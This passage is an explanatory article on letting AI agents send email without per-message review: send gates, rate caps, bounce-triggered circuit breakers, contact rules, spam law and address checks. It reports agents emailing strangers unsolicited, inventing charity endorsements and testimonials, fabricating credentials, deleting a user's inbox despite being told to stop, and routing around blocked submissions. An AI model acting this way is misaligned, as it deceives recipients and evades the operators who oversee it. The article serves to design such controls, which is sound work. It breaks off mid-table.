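# Letting AI Systems Send Messages Without Review: Contact Rules, Rate Caps, Bounce-Based Stops and Labels

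## What an autonomy envelope is and how automated messages are sent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model whose output directly controls other software, for example to search the web, edit a file or send an email. An organisation that lets an agent write to outsiders can have an employee read each draft and accept or reject it, which is called per-message approval. It can also set conditions in advance and let the agent send, without review, every message that meets them. This set of conditions is called the autonomy envelope. The operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and answers for what it sends, writes the conditions, and the agent cannot change them.

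The vocabulary for autonomy envelopes is new, and papers use different terms for nearly the same idea. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a framework for deploying agents in organisations, uses "Agent Operating Envelope". *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) uses "delegation envelope", and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses "bounded authority envelope".

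For example, a small software firm might use an agent to write follow-up emails to potential customers. The agent may write to people who asked for a demonstration, trial users who agreed to follow-up, and event attendees who opted in. It may send at most 40 messages a day and 8 an hour, and no more than one to the same person in 7 days. It stops sending at the third hard bounce in a day. A hard bounce is a permanent delivery failure, usually because the address does not exist. Every message carries a label stating that an AI system sent it and for whom. If the agent drafts an email to a stranger whose address it found on the web, an employee must review it before it is sent.

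Operators want an autonomy envelope because both alternatives, approving every message and sending without limits, have known faults. If a person must approve every message, a demonstration request that arrives on Friday evening may not get an answer until Monday. The approvals themselves are quick. In a simulation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve every action spent about 142 seconds on 18 of them, a pace at which the firm's 40 messages would take a little over five minutes a day. But reviewers become less careful with repetition. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers met one clearly dangerous command among a coding agent's ordinary permission prompts. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after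 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic sells the automated alternative, and reviewing commands is different from reviewing messages, but *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among reviewers of AI-written code. Of those whose approval rate shifted noticeably over time, 65% had moved towards approving more. Sending without limits has gone wrong more visibly. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the AI Village project's agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails in December 2025, and the blogger behind AI Weirdness once got six emails from an agent within a minute.

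### The conditions for sending

Between the agent and the mail system stands the send gate, an ordinary program that receives each proposed message and runs the checks. It sends a message only if all of these hold:

- the lead type is on the allowed list;
- the recipient is verified, as a real address belonging to the right person;
- no rate cap is reached;
- the circuit breaker is closed;
- the label is attached.

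Otherwise it holds the message for a person. "Closed" has its electrical meaning, in which a closed breaker lets current through and an open one has tripped. Here the breaker trips at the third hard bounce and stays open until someone resets it.

For a message $m$ at time $t$, the rule is a conjunction:

$$\text{send}(m,t) = L(m) \land R(m,t) \land C(m,t) \land B(t) \land D(m)$$

The letters stand for lead type, recipient, caps, breaker and disclosure label. The conditions are joined by "and", so doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. Even an ideal lead does not justify a ninth message in the hour. Armesto and Kolb prove for their own version that, with the possible actions held fixed, tightening any condition can only shrink the set of permitted actions. An operator who adds a check may block useful mail but cannot let through anything the old rule would have stopped.

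Suppose that at 10:40 on a Tuesday the agent proposes a note to someone who asked for a demonstration the day before. The gate finds the request in the firm's records, along with a verified address. It counts 22 messages so far today, 6 of them in the past hour, and none to this person in the past week. There has been one hard bounce since midnight, and the label is in place, so the gate lets the note go out. If 8 messages had gone out in the past hour, the gate would have held the same note. The caps and the breaker depend on what the agent has already done, so someone reading a single draft cannot apply them. Armesto and Kolb make the general point that each step in a series can be permissible by itself while the whole series is not, so a rule for agents must constrain cumulative risk as well as single actions.

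They also describe a softer envelope for conditions that a program can only estimate. It permits an action if the probability that all the conditions hold exceeds a threshold, which is higher for more severe actions. The program doesn't need to estimate the firm's counts, but it sometimes has to estimate whether an address belongs to the right person.

The system's designer can choose whether to block a message that fails the gate's checks or hold it for a person to review. Nylas, which sells email tools to developers, publishes a worked example of an agent that sends without review, in which the gate blocks a failing message and logs the reason. Holding the message may save a useful email but takes someone's time, and if most messages are held, the operator is back to approving them one at a time.

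Standing rules can easily end up sending most decisions back to a person. One group of Yan's participants set rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including sending or publishing information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them one by one. They blocked less of the agent's overreach (actions outside the assigned task) than people who had approved every action individually, by about 20 percentage points. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 15 did so automatically and participants had approved the other 133. The experiment had no caps or breaker and its participants came from outside the software industry, so its results can't show how well the firm's envelope would work. They do suggest that writing rules in advance doesn't protect anyone if most of the rules defer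 the decision.

With an autonomy envelope, a person approves the rules for sending messages instead of each message. Armesto and Kolb compare this to the way institutions already delegate, by ratifying rules instead of every act under them. Cuneo and colleagues make the same distinction in their scale of independence, where an agent at level 2 needs explicit human approval for each consequential outside action and an agent at level 3 carries out a defined class of them without it. An operator can move from one level to the other without changing the model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) accordingly treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability.

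Writing "send at most 40 emails a day" into the agent's prompt, the text that gives the model its instructions, does not create an envelope. The model may well comply, but nothing stops message 41 if it miscounts or is persuaded to ignore the rule. Yan cites a safety researcher who had told an agent to "confirm before acting"; it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Cuneo and colleagues want important prohibitions enforced independently of the agent's interpretation where feasible, and Nylas advises developers to keep the model out of the checks altogether.

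### From the gate to the inbox

Once the gate passes a message, it hands the message to a sending service, a company that runs mail servers for its customers. AWS's *How email sending works in Amazon SES* describes the steps for a typical one, Amazon's Simple Email Service (SES). If the gate's request fails, SES returns an error and drops the email. Otherwise, SES returns a message ID that the operator can store to match later reports to this email. SES then assembles the message, scans it for viruses and questionable content, and sends it. The first delivery attempt usually follows within milliseconds, and the operator cannot recall the email after that.

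In rare cases, SES accepts an email but returns an error, and a program that retries then sends a second copy. A gate that counts only the requests reported as successful misses the first copy, so a person can receive two messages despite the firm's limit of one per person in 7 days.

SES passes the email on by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which mail servers use to exchange email. The current text is Klensin (2025), *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, which the IETF, the body that maintains the Internet's technical standards, has approved as an Internet Standard. The sending server looks up which machines receive mail for the recipient's domain (the part of the address after the @), connects to one, and gives it the sender's address, the recipient's address, and then the content. SMTP calls the addressing part the "envelope", but this has nothing to do with permission to send. The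 firm can use the sender's address on this envelope to receive failure reports.

The receiving server replies to each command by accepting it or by returning a temporary or permanent error. If it accepts the whole message, it becomes responsible for it, and the standard requires it to either deliver the email or report that it could not. In practice, servers do not always do so. Klensin calls dropping mail without notice "extremely dangerous" but concedes that the standard permits it because so much of today's mail is junk.

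The recipient's spam filter also blocks unwanted automated mail, but it does not replace the envelope, because it protects the recipient, uses rules the sender does not see, and acts only on messages that have already been sent. *Agentic AI in Lead Generation* (Vekaria, 2026) reports that the email security company Mimecast blocked over 290 million emails sent with a single AI outreach tool in one year. Those senders had either no working envelope or a very wide one. Filtering can also hurt the sender, since Gmail counts the messages it filters automatically, as well as those that users report, when it rates a sender's domain.

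### What comes back to the sender

An operator learns what happened to its mail from a handful of signals that travel at very different speeds.

| Signal | What produces it | When it reaches the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Request error | The sending service refuses the message | At once |
| Hard bounce during the connection | The receiving server rejects the address | Right after the delivery attempt |
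| Hard bounce after acceptance | The receiving server takes the message, then fails to deliver it | Later, in some cases by days |
| Final soft bounce | A temporary fault, such as a full mailbox, outlasts every retry | When the service gives up, often after days |
| Complaint | The recipient marks the message as spam, at a provider that reports this | After the recipient has seen it and reacted |
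| Gmail spam rate | Gmail users mark messages as spam and Google shows the sender a percentage | Usually within 24 hours, if the volume is large enough |

The retries explain the slow rows. SMTP servers should generally wait at least 30 minutes between attempts and keep trying for at least four or five days. SES also keeps retrying when it cannot find the recipient's domain, so a mistake after the @ may take far longer to surface than a mistake before it. However, SES can report a hard bounce without attempting delivery. AWS's *Understanding email deliverability in Amazon SES* describes a shared list of addresses that recently hard-bounced for any SES customer. If the firm's agent writes to one of them, SES accepts the request and then reports a hard bounce.

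None of this stops an agent by itself. SES customers must choose how to receive bounce and complaint notices, and one option is plain email, according to AWS's *Receiving Amazon SES notifications through email*. If the notices go to a mailbox that isn't connected to the gate, the breaker's count stays at zero no matter how many addresses fail.

Complaint data is less complete than bounce data. Most providers that pass on complaints withhold the complainant's address, so AWS forwards a list of the recipients who might have complained. If an agent addresses each email to one person, that list has only one name. Gmail doesn't send individual complaints, which AWS's *Understanding Google Postmaster Tools (spam complaints) for Amazon SES email senders* says is to protect users from trackers. Gmail instead provides a spam rate that covers only personal Gmail accounts. Google's *Postmaster Tools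 dashboards* warns that this rate can look low because Gmail is already sending most of the mail to the spam folder. Google's *Feedback Loop* breaks complaints down by campaign. Both kinds of data are available only above a certain volume, and AWS advises senders who see no data to check again after sending thousands of emails. At 40 a day, the firm would need months to send that many, and most of its leads probably use work addresses, which the spam rate doesn't cover.

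Some outcomes produce no signal. The firm isn't notified when one of its emails goes to the spam folder or when a server silently discards it. A delivery report means only that the recipient's mail server accepted the message. The firm also doesn't learn that a recipient is annoyed unless the recipient presses a button. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, the software founder JayJay found two unrequested emails from AI agents relevant and honest about their origin but still objected to the practice, and a circuit breaker would not detect an objection published there.

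Mailbox providers also track sender reputation, which AWS defines as a measure of confidence that an address or domain is not a source of spam. Gmail rates domains as bad, low, medium or high, and almost always rejects mail from a "bad" domain or files it as spam. Sending services also monitor bounces and complaints, and SES may cut a customer's sending quota or close the account if there are too many. A domain's rating applies to all the programs that send from it. tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Outbox Is Your Next Deliverability Incident* points out that an agent that earns complaints on a company's main domain can therefore push the company's password resets into spam folders. The firm's breaker counts hard bounces, which for a sender this small are the only warning of such damage that tends to arrive promptly and identify the address that failed.

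## Which people the system may contact on its own

The send gate first checks whether the lead's type is on the allowed list. A lead is a person or organisation the operator might contact, and a lead type groups leads who came into contact with the operator in the same way. A program can only apply a type defined by a recorded event, such as a form submission, an email reply or a purchase. "Seems interested in our product" can't define a lead type because no record shows whether it is true.

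Leads range from people waiting for an answer to people the sender would be contacting cold. Cold contact is a first message to someone who did not ask for it and has no prior relationship with the sender.

| Lead type | Event on record | What the agent might send without review |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | The person wrote to the operator | An answer |
| Request | The person submitted a form, for example to ask for a demonstration | Follow-up on the request |
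| Opt-in | The person ticked a box agreeing to marketing | The marketing described beside the box |
| Customer | The person bought something | Messages about the purchase, perhaps offers of similar products |
| Third-party list | The person gave an address to someone else, such as a conference organiser | Nothing |
| Cold contact | None | Nothing |

The example firm lets the system contact people who have made a request or opted in. Other operators will set different rules. Nylas warns that a fixed list of permitted recipients suits agents that write to colleagues or known customers, but blocks valid messages from a sales tool that emails any prospect. A list of lead types is less rigid than a list of addresses because new people can qualify at any time, though only through their own action, such as making a request or opting in.

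### Why the agent must not assign the type

The gate should look up the lead type in the operator's own records. If the agent supplies it, the allowed list restricts very little, because an agent that may write to "people who have shown interest" also gets to decide who has shown interest. Even an honest agent with instructions to find customers could easily take a public complaint about a competitor's product as a sign of interest.

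The AI Village, in which a nonprofit called Sage gives agents their own computers, email accounts and a new goal every week or so, offers some evidence of how wrong that judgement can be. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote a poverty project and a game, mostly to addresses that did not exist. The majority of the emails contained fabricated claims, such as partnerships with charities. An agent that invents a partnership could also classify a stranger as an "existing partner". Reading the agents' reasoning would not reliably catch this. The Village team searched 109,000 summaries of that reasoning and found 64 cases where an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did it, but agents also made false claims with no such sign.

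Replies are the easiest type of message to identify from a record. Nylas (2026) describes a rule that treats an outgoing email as a reply if the request to send it includes the ID of an earlier message, and as a new message otherwise. This check runs outside the model, but the agent may have filled in the request and could attach an old ID to a new sales pitch. Nylas also advises developers to take a reply's recipients from the original thread instead of from the model, which would limit such a pitch to people already in the conversation.

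The agent must also be unable to create the events that permit contact. An agent that can edit the customer database can add a demonstration request, and one with a web browser can fill in the firm's public form under someone else's name. It is safest to have the web server, payment system and mail server write these records and to give the agent read-only access.

### The AI Village kindness emails

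On 22 December 2025 the Village's operators told ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The instruction didn't mention email, but the agents could hardly collect confirmations from many people without writing to them.

According to AI Digest's summary of the week, which was written by a model and warns of possible inaccuracies, Claude Opus 4.5 thanked 11 developers by email on the first day and Claude Haiku sent 24 such emails. The agents verified that each email had gone out by looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and checking the Sent folder, but they took much less care to confirm how recipients responded. By Christmas Day the tally had reached 157 acts, and the summary mentions one confirmed positive response, from a chair-caning business.

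In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) used the project's public logs to reconstruct how one email reached Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language.

| 25 December, UTC | What Claude Opus 4.5 did |
|---|---|
| 18:14 | Emailed the programmer Anders Hejlsberg |
| 18:28 | Emailed Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python |
| 18:37 | Reported finding Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email |
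| 18:39 | Reported typing the subject line |
| 18:42 | Reported typing a six-paragraph message |
| 18:43 | Reported sending it, and that the Sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59 |

Pike responded with a furious public post, and Van Rossum replied "Stop." The developer Dan Abramov wrote to the agents that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked them to confirm that they had discussed the matter.

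The logs show no sign that Pike had ever been in touch with the project. A gate that required a recorded event would have held the email at the first check, however grateful the agent expected him to be. The message was polite and labeled as coming from an AI system, so checks for tone or a label would not have stopped it.

The operators first changed the agents' prompt, telling them on 26 December not to send unsolicited email to anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents dropped the emails and began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, and 37 minutes later the operators also ruled out GitHub comments and proposed code changes. By spring 2026 the rule was broader. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), a fundraising post by one of the agents, quotes an instruction against "unsolicited outreach to humans", including posts on websites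 that had not expressed interest in them.

In April 2026 the operators added a tool for requesting approval. According to Binksmith (2026), in *How the AI Village works*, an agent must name the recipient and submit the content, and the operators approve the request if they expect the message to provide "substantial value to the human recipient". Binksmith, who co-created the project, says they introduced the system because agents often overestimated that value or ignored it.

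So the operators went back to approving each message for first contact with people, which brought the usual delays. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* (also a model's summary) says that a bug lost all the requests from the approval tool's first day and that approvals were slow after that. The tool also doesn't enforce denials. When the operators deny a request, the agent receives a prompt not to go ahead, but it can still send email.

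### Testing the exemptions for replies and for other AIs

The agents don't need approval to reply to people who contacted them first, or to contact AIs outside the Village. Both exemptions are sensible in ordinary cases, but each has a gap that an operator who copied it would need to close.

Van Rossum sent an agent the message "Stop." A literal reading of the exemption for replies would let the agent answer with another email. Abramov's complaint, by contrast, asked for an answer, though a person probably should have given it. A gate that records only "reply received" would treat both messages as permission to write. The gate should therefore check for refusals before it checks the lead type, so that a refusal overrides the permission a reply normally creates. Automatic out-of-office notices need similar treatment because nobody wrote them to start a conversation.

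Old conversations are another problem, because someone who asked a support question a year ago did write first, and an agent could use that thread to send them a sales pitch. A narrower rule would allow one reply to each incoming message, within a couple of weeks, and only to people already in the thread. The exemption also depends on control over first messages, because an agent that can send 100 cold emails and gets three replies may then write freely to those three people.

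The exemption for AIs assumes that a message to an AI does not burden a person. In March 2026, before the approval tool existed, the Village's operators asked their agents to interact with outside agents. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) reports that within 30 minutes the agents had opened more than 20 "outreach issues", public notes on the GitHub pages of other agent projects. The people who maintain such projects normally read these notes. Later that week, email quarantines and website errors blocked the agents' attempts to submit a policy comment to NIST, the US standards agency, and an outside contact, partly an AI, helped to submit it for them. That was probably harmless, but an agent could use the same route to pass on a message that its own operators would have refused.

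A high volume of messages can be a burden even if no person reads them. During the Village's 2026 fundraiser, the agents promoted it mostly to other AIs. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents with 37 writers and 3,366 posts. Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments, or about 56 per post. An operator who exempts AI recipients from approval still needs to cap the rate of messages sent to them.

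It will also become harder to tell whether a recipient is an AI. JayJay, the founder who received two emails from agents after posting on Hacker News, expects people to use agents to screen their mail. If a screening agent reads every message first, an agent looking for permission to send could decide that almost any address belongs to an AI. The gate could again rely on a record, treating an address as an AI's only if its owner has listed it in a public registry for agents, and hold messages to all other addresses.

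### What the law permits

In the US, the CAN-SPAM Act lets a business send marketing email to people who have not consented, until they opt out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, lists the conditions in its guide for businesses. Each message must have accurate sender information, an honest subject line, a notice that it is an advertisement, a valid postal address and an explanation of how to opt out. The same rules apply to email between businesses.

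The maximum penalty was $53,088 per email as of July 2026, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). If the firm's agent used a template without a postal address for one day, the theoretical maximum for its 40 messages would be about $2.1 million. The operator remains responsible if it hires another company to send the mail, and both companies may be liable.

Most of these conditions do not apply to "transactional or relationship" messages, such as a receipt, a safety notice or an update on an order. The FTC reads this category narrowly and classifies a message by its text. In one FTC example, a message about a shipped order ends with a line inviting the customer to see some new products, and it most likely remains transactional. In another, the advertising comes first and the order update last, so the message is commercial despite its subject line, "Your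 Account Statement". A gate can check the database to confirm that the recipient is a customer, but an agent that writes its own text can still turn an exempt message into an advertisement. The simplest precaution is to include the postal address and opt-out in every message.

CAN-SPAM would have done little about the kindness emails, because it covers messages whose primary purpose is commercial, and a thank-you note from a nonprofit project doesn't advertise anything. The two emails to JayJay were commercial. The text he quotes from them includes neither the postal address nor the opt-out that the law requires, though he may have left out a footer.

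In the UK, the answer depends on who holds the address. Marketing email falls under the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR), and personal data under the UK GDPR. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains that PECR lets a business email a company without consent if it does not hide its identity and gives an address for opting out. Sole traders and some partnerships count as individuals. They must have consented, or the sender must qualify for the "soft opt-in", which has four conditions:

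- the sender obtained the address during a sale or the negotiation of one;
- the message advertises the sender's own similar products;
- the person had a clear chance to refuse when giving the address;
- every later message offers that chance again.

The system may therefore be allowed to email some people who attended an event but not others. In one ICO example, a conference organiser decides it may email past delegates at their company addresses about future events, although it had not told them it would. The same email would breach PECR if sent to a sole trader or to a delegate's personal address. The ICO advises senders who are unsure to treat an address as an individual's, and a gate can do the same by default.

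A work address that identifies a person is still personal data, so the operator also needs a lawful basis under the UK GDPR. Where PECR does not require consent, this will often be "legitimate interests". The operator must identify a legitimate interest, show that using the data is necessary for it, and weigh it against the person's interests and rights. The operator has to do that weighing because a program can't, but can do it once for each lead type before the agent starts. An operator who takes personal data from public sources must generally tell the person within a month, so an agent that gathers thousands of leads can oblige the operator to notify thousands of people even if it has not sent any messages.

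According to National Law Review, the ICO's view is that consent cannot pass from one sender to another and covers only the address the person gave. An opt-in therefore doesn't cover a second address that the agent finds for the same person. The ICO updated its email guidance in April 2026, and the only substantive change it lists is a new soft opt-in for charities.

The EU's ePrivacy Directive, on which PECR is based, likewise requires consent for marketing email to individuals, with an exception for existing customers. Each member state decides how to protect companies, so an operator has to check the rule for cold email to businesses country by country. The EU's GDPR allows direct marketing on the basis of legitimate interests and gives everyone an absolute right to object to it.

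Calls need more permission than email. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) generally forbids calls to a cell phone with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person has given prior express consent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial, as ComplianceHub.Wiki notes. For marketing calls, the FCC's rules require written consent, which the law firm Steptoe describes as a signed agreement with several disclosures. In February 2026 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, found that the Act does not support the written requirement. Inside Global Tech (2026) describes the decision's reach as limited, and callers still need consent in some form. In October the FCC was considering a request to exempt political callers, including those using AI voices, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without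 consent* (2026). UK law is also stricter on automated marketing calls than on email, since even companies must have consented to the calls.

US law on texts is less settled. NCLC, a consumer law centre, explains that people can now rarely sue over automated texts under the TCPA's consent rule, because the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of an autodialer in 2021 and several courts do not regard a text as an artificial voice. In 2026 the Seventh Circuit also ruled out private suits over texts that violate do-not-call rules, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026). Other courts may disagree, so an operator who texts people across the country should not base the system's contact rules on these decisions.

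If someone requests a demonstration and includes a phone number, the firm may be justified in emailing them immediately but not in calling them with an AI voice. The allowed list should therefore name the channel as well as the lead type.

Companies that filter email can treat a message as spam even if it is legal. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* compares two industry views of abuse. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, counts any bulk email sent without verifiable permission as spam, while M3AAWG, an industry body, focuses on deceptive practices such as lookalike domains. The article finds that the kindness emails fit Spamhaus's definition, although they came from legitimate accounts.

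### Opt-outs and the suppression list

A suppression list holds the addresses the operator must never write to again because the person opted out or complained, or because the address failed. The gate checks this list first and blocks any message to an address on it, whatever the lead type.

CAN-SPAM gives a sender 10 business days to honour an opt-out. The firm's limit of one message per person in 7 days would allow at least one more email in that time. The delay is unnecessary, because a program can add the address to the opt-out list as soon as the request arrives. The law also requires the opt-out route to keep working for at least 30 days after each message. The sender can't charge a fee, ask for personal details beyond an email address, or require more than a reply or a visit to a single web page.

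People who opt out by replying use their own words, so a filter that looks for "stop" or "unsubscribe" would catch van Rossum's reply but could miss Abramov's remark about spam and kindness. A language model is better at recognising such refusals, and the operator can safely let it add addresses to the list as long as only a person can remove them. Adding an address by mistake loses the firm a lead, which is less harmful than removing one by mistake and emailing someone who has already refused.

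The opt-out list must cover every agent and program that sends for the operator. Abramov asked the agent that had emailed him to tell "the entire village", but each of the Village's agents has its own mailbox and memory. Those memories are a poor place to keep opt-outs because, according to Binksmith, agents must periodically rewrite them to save space, and one may forget that it has a Twitter account.

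Some opt-outs cover only part of what an operator sends. The FTC lets senders offer a menu of message types to opt out of, as long as one option stops all marketing. For calls and texts, *The FCC Rewrote Its Robocall Rules Before They Ever Took Effect* (Gayed, 2026) reports that FCC rules in effect since 25 November 2026 let callers apply an opt-out from an informational message to that category only, and designate an exclusive method for opting out. An operator who limits opt-outs by category must store the channel and category with each one. Stopping all messages after any opt-out is simpler and less likely to annoy people, but it could block a fraud alert that the person wanted.

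The ICO recommends keeping a "do not email or text" list and checking new marketing lists against it. It recommends this even for companies, although PECR does not strictly oblige senders to honour their opt-outs. The firm has to keep a person's entry on the list when it deletes the rest of their record, because otherwise the next batch of leads may bring the same address back as a new one. If the agent finds a different address for someone who has opted out, the check will miss the match unless it also compares names, and a person should review any likely match.

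### Would the owner have written personally?

JayJay proposes six rules for email from agents. The message should disclose that an agent researched and wrote it, name the public source that prompted it, avoid flattery and false urgency, and make a specific offer that suits the recipient. The agent should contact only people whom its owner "would have contacted personally" and stop after one message unless the person replies.

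The last rule is meant to restore a limit on how many cold emails a sender can send. Writing a well-researched one used to take a person some minutes. An agent can write a different, accurate email to every person it finds, so good writing no longer indicates that the sender chose the recipient with care. JayJay objected that the agents had turned a comment in a public discussion into a sales lead.

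The rule is hard to use as a condition in an envelope because no record shows whom the owner would have contacted. If the agent decides, it is again assigning its own permission, and if the owner decides for each lead, the owner is back to approving messages one at a time. The answer also depends on how much time the owner is assumed to have. A founder with a free afternoon might write to five strangers, and one with unlimited time might write to thousands.

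The rule also covers only the sender's side. Many salespeople would personally email a stranger who did not want to hear from them, and an admirer might well have written to Pike. The Village's criterion of substantial value is about the recipient, and would exclude some messages that an owner would gladly have sent. Neither test can run inside a gate, because both need someone's judgement about a particular person.

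An operator can still get part of what JayJay wants. The owner can choose a list of people in advance, and the gate can treat being on that list as a recorded event, so that the owner's choice replaces the recipient's request. The gate can enforce the one-message rule using its own log. The owner can also limit first messages to the number they could have written by hand, perhaps five a day.

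## Checking that the recipient is real and is the right person

If a lead's type is on the allowed list, the gate next checks the recipient's address. The example firm requires a "verified" recipient, which could refer to whether the address accepts mail, whether it belongs to the person the firm means to reach, or where the firm got it.

Whether an address works, whether it belongs to the intended person, and whether that person wants the email are separate questions. The address that an agent found for Rob Pike worked and was his, but he did not want the email. If a customer named Ann Lee mistypes her address in the firm's form, the firm may end up with a working address that belongs to a different Ann Lee.

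Commercial checkers mostly test whether an address accepts mail. Amazon's email service, SES, added one in December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon SES announces email validation*, 2025) and can run it on every outgoing email.

### What each check can show

The simplest check is whether the address has a mailbox name, an @ and a domain. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent tried to email two meeting attendees by entering their names, and the email tool rejected the request. The agent then looked up the addresses and sent the email. If it had instead made up two correctly formatted addresses, they would have passed this check.

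The gate can then look up the domain in the Domain Name System (DNS), the Internet's directory of names. The domain's MX records list the servers that receive its mail. If the domain doesn't exist, no email can reach it. A domain without an MX record may still receive mail, because the IETF's SMTP standard has sending servers try the domain's own machine instead. The lookup doesn't check the part of the address before the @, so an address for an invented employee at a real company passes.

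A checker can test the mailbox itself by starting a delivery to the receiving server, giving the recipient's address and disconnecting before sending any content. The server normally replies with code 250 if it accepts the address and 550 if it finds no such mailbox. SMTP also has a command for verifying addresses, VRFY, but a site may disable it for security reasons. Its server then returns 252, which doesn't confirm whether the mailbox exists.

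The documentation for Postfix, a mail server program that can probe addresses this way, explains why the results can be misleading. A server may accept an address and bounce the email later. It may also refuse a probe because it blocks the machine that sent it, and Postfix then treats a live address as undeliverable. Some servers check recipients only after they have received the whole message, so a probe can't test their addresses.

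Probing too often can also get an agent blocked. Spammers probe servers to discover valid addresses, so an agent that guesses ten variants of a name and probes each one looks just like a spammer. The SMTP standard lets a server close the connection when a client tries many invalid addresses.

Some domains accept mail for every address, whether or not the mailbox exists. Mailgun, another email service, reports that the validity of an address at such a domain "cannot be determined". The gate should treat this result as a pass or a failure depending on where the address came from. If the customer typed the address into the firm's form, the gate can reasonably send the message. If the agent supplied it, the gate should hold the message, since an invented address would get the same result.

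Checkers combine these tests into an overall grade. AWS's *How to improve email sender reputation with Amazon SES Email Validation* describes six tests and an overall verdict of high, medium or low confidence. The mailbox test only predicts whether the mailbox exists, and in AWS's sample result an address is rated "high" overall even though its mailbox test returned "medium". A gate meant to block messages to nonexistent mailboxes should therefore check the mailbox result separately.

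Two details of AWS's service could cause trouble in a send gate. Its sample code for a registration form accepts an address if the checker fails to respond, and flags it for review. That suits a form, which would otherwise turn away a customer, but an unattended gate should hold the message. The automatic version of the service reports each email it suppresses as a permanent bounce, with a subtype that gives the reason. If the gate ignores the subtype, its circuit breaker will count these unsent emails as bounces.

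Role addresses, such as support@ or billing@, usually lead to a shared mailbox. Address checkers recognise them by name and let the operator decide whether to accept them. AWS's example company accepts them from business customers but not from consumers. A customer who gives a billing@ address presumably wants mail sent there. But if an agent writes to info@ because it could not find a person's address, it has not reached the right person.

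None of these tests can reliably detect a spam trap, an address that exposes senders who write without permission. Traps accept mail by design. Their owners never reveal them, according to Spamhaus' *Spamtraps*, so an operator can't look them up. A trap does provide evidence about how the sender got the address, as Word to the Wise's *What Spamtraps Tell Us* (2025) explains.

| Trap | How it arises | What a hit suggests |
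|---|---|---|
| Pristine | Nobody ever used or published the address | A purchased list |
| Seeded | The owner hid the address online, for example in a page's source code | Someone scraped the web |
| Typo | The domain resembles a common one, such as homail.com | Errors in data entry |
| Recycled | A provider closed the mailbox, rejected its mail for often a year or more, then quietly reopened it | The sender went back to old addresses |

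An agent can hit several kinds of spam trap without buying a list. If it collects addresses from web pages, it may pick up seeded traps. If it invents an address at a domain that accepts all mail, the domain may belong to a trap owner, who couldn't tell the invented address from one on a bought list. Recycled traps are a reason to keep hard-bounced addresses on the suppression list permanently, because a checker may later report those addresses as live.

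Spamhaus advises senders to fix how they collect addresses rather than hunt for spam traps. Word to the Wise, an email consultancy, gives the same advice to clients who ask it to remove traps from a list, and tries to find out why the list includes people who never opted in.

### The AI Village emails to charities and journalists

An agent can be a very poor source of email addresses. In 2025, the AI Village's agents tried to send roughly 300 emails, mostly to invented addresses, and only a few dozen reached anyone. Tekofsky's November 2025 post *What Do We Tell the Humans?* traces the emails to four Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5), which wrote to NGOs and game journalists over two weeks.

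Many of the false claims in the emails grew out of a rejection. Opus 4.1 had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the agents promoted it to NGOs. Only Heifer International replied, and it declined twice. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and later emails built on that claim. Sonnet 4.5 told GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, but another agent had run that test. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 eventually described it as validated by Heifer and "deploying globally", even though its own notes still recorded the rejection.

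The emails about the puzzle game also contained false claims, though these did not stem from a misreported rejection. The agents invented testimonials and user numbers, and Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 looked better, but each sent only seven emails. Gemini's were all accurate, while GPT-5's included some of the same false endorsements. In the puzzle campaign, most of the Claude agents sent five to ten emails before they started misstating facts, so seven is too few to show how either model would have done over dozens.

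An address checker would have stopped many of the emails sent to invented addresses, but the false claims would still have reached the same few dozen people. The invented addresses limited the harm, because many more NGOs and journalists would have received false claims if the agents had looked up real ones.

An agent can also mistake data it invented for real data. Tekofsky reports that another agent in the Village, OpenAI's o3, often filled gaps with plausible placeholders, including a made-up name and password for a Twitter account. When o3 later compressed its notes, it could lose track of what it had made up. If an operator asks such an agent where an address came from, it may unknowingly give a wrong answer. Operators therefore have to keep the record of each address's source outside the agent, and software that the agent can't edit should write that record when the address first arrives.

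### Why the source matters more than the checker

Suppose a firm runs two batches of 1,000 addresses through a checker that catches 90% of dead addresses and wrongly rejects 5% of live ones. These rates are round numbers for illustration.

| | Good source | Bad source |
|---|---|---|
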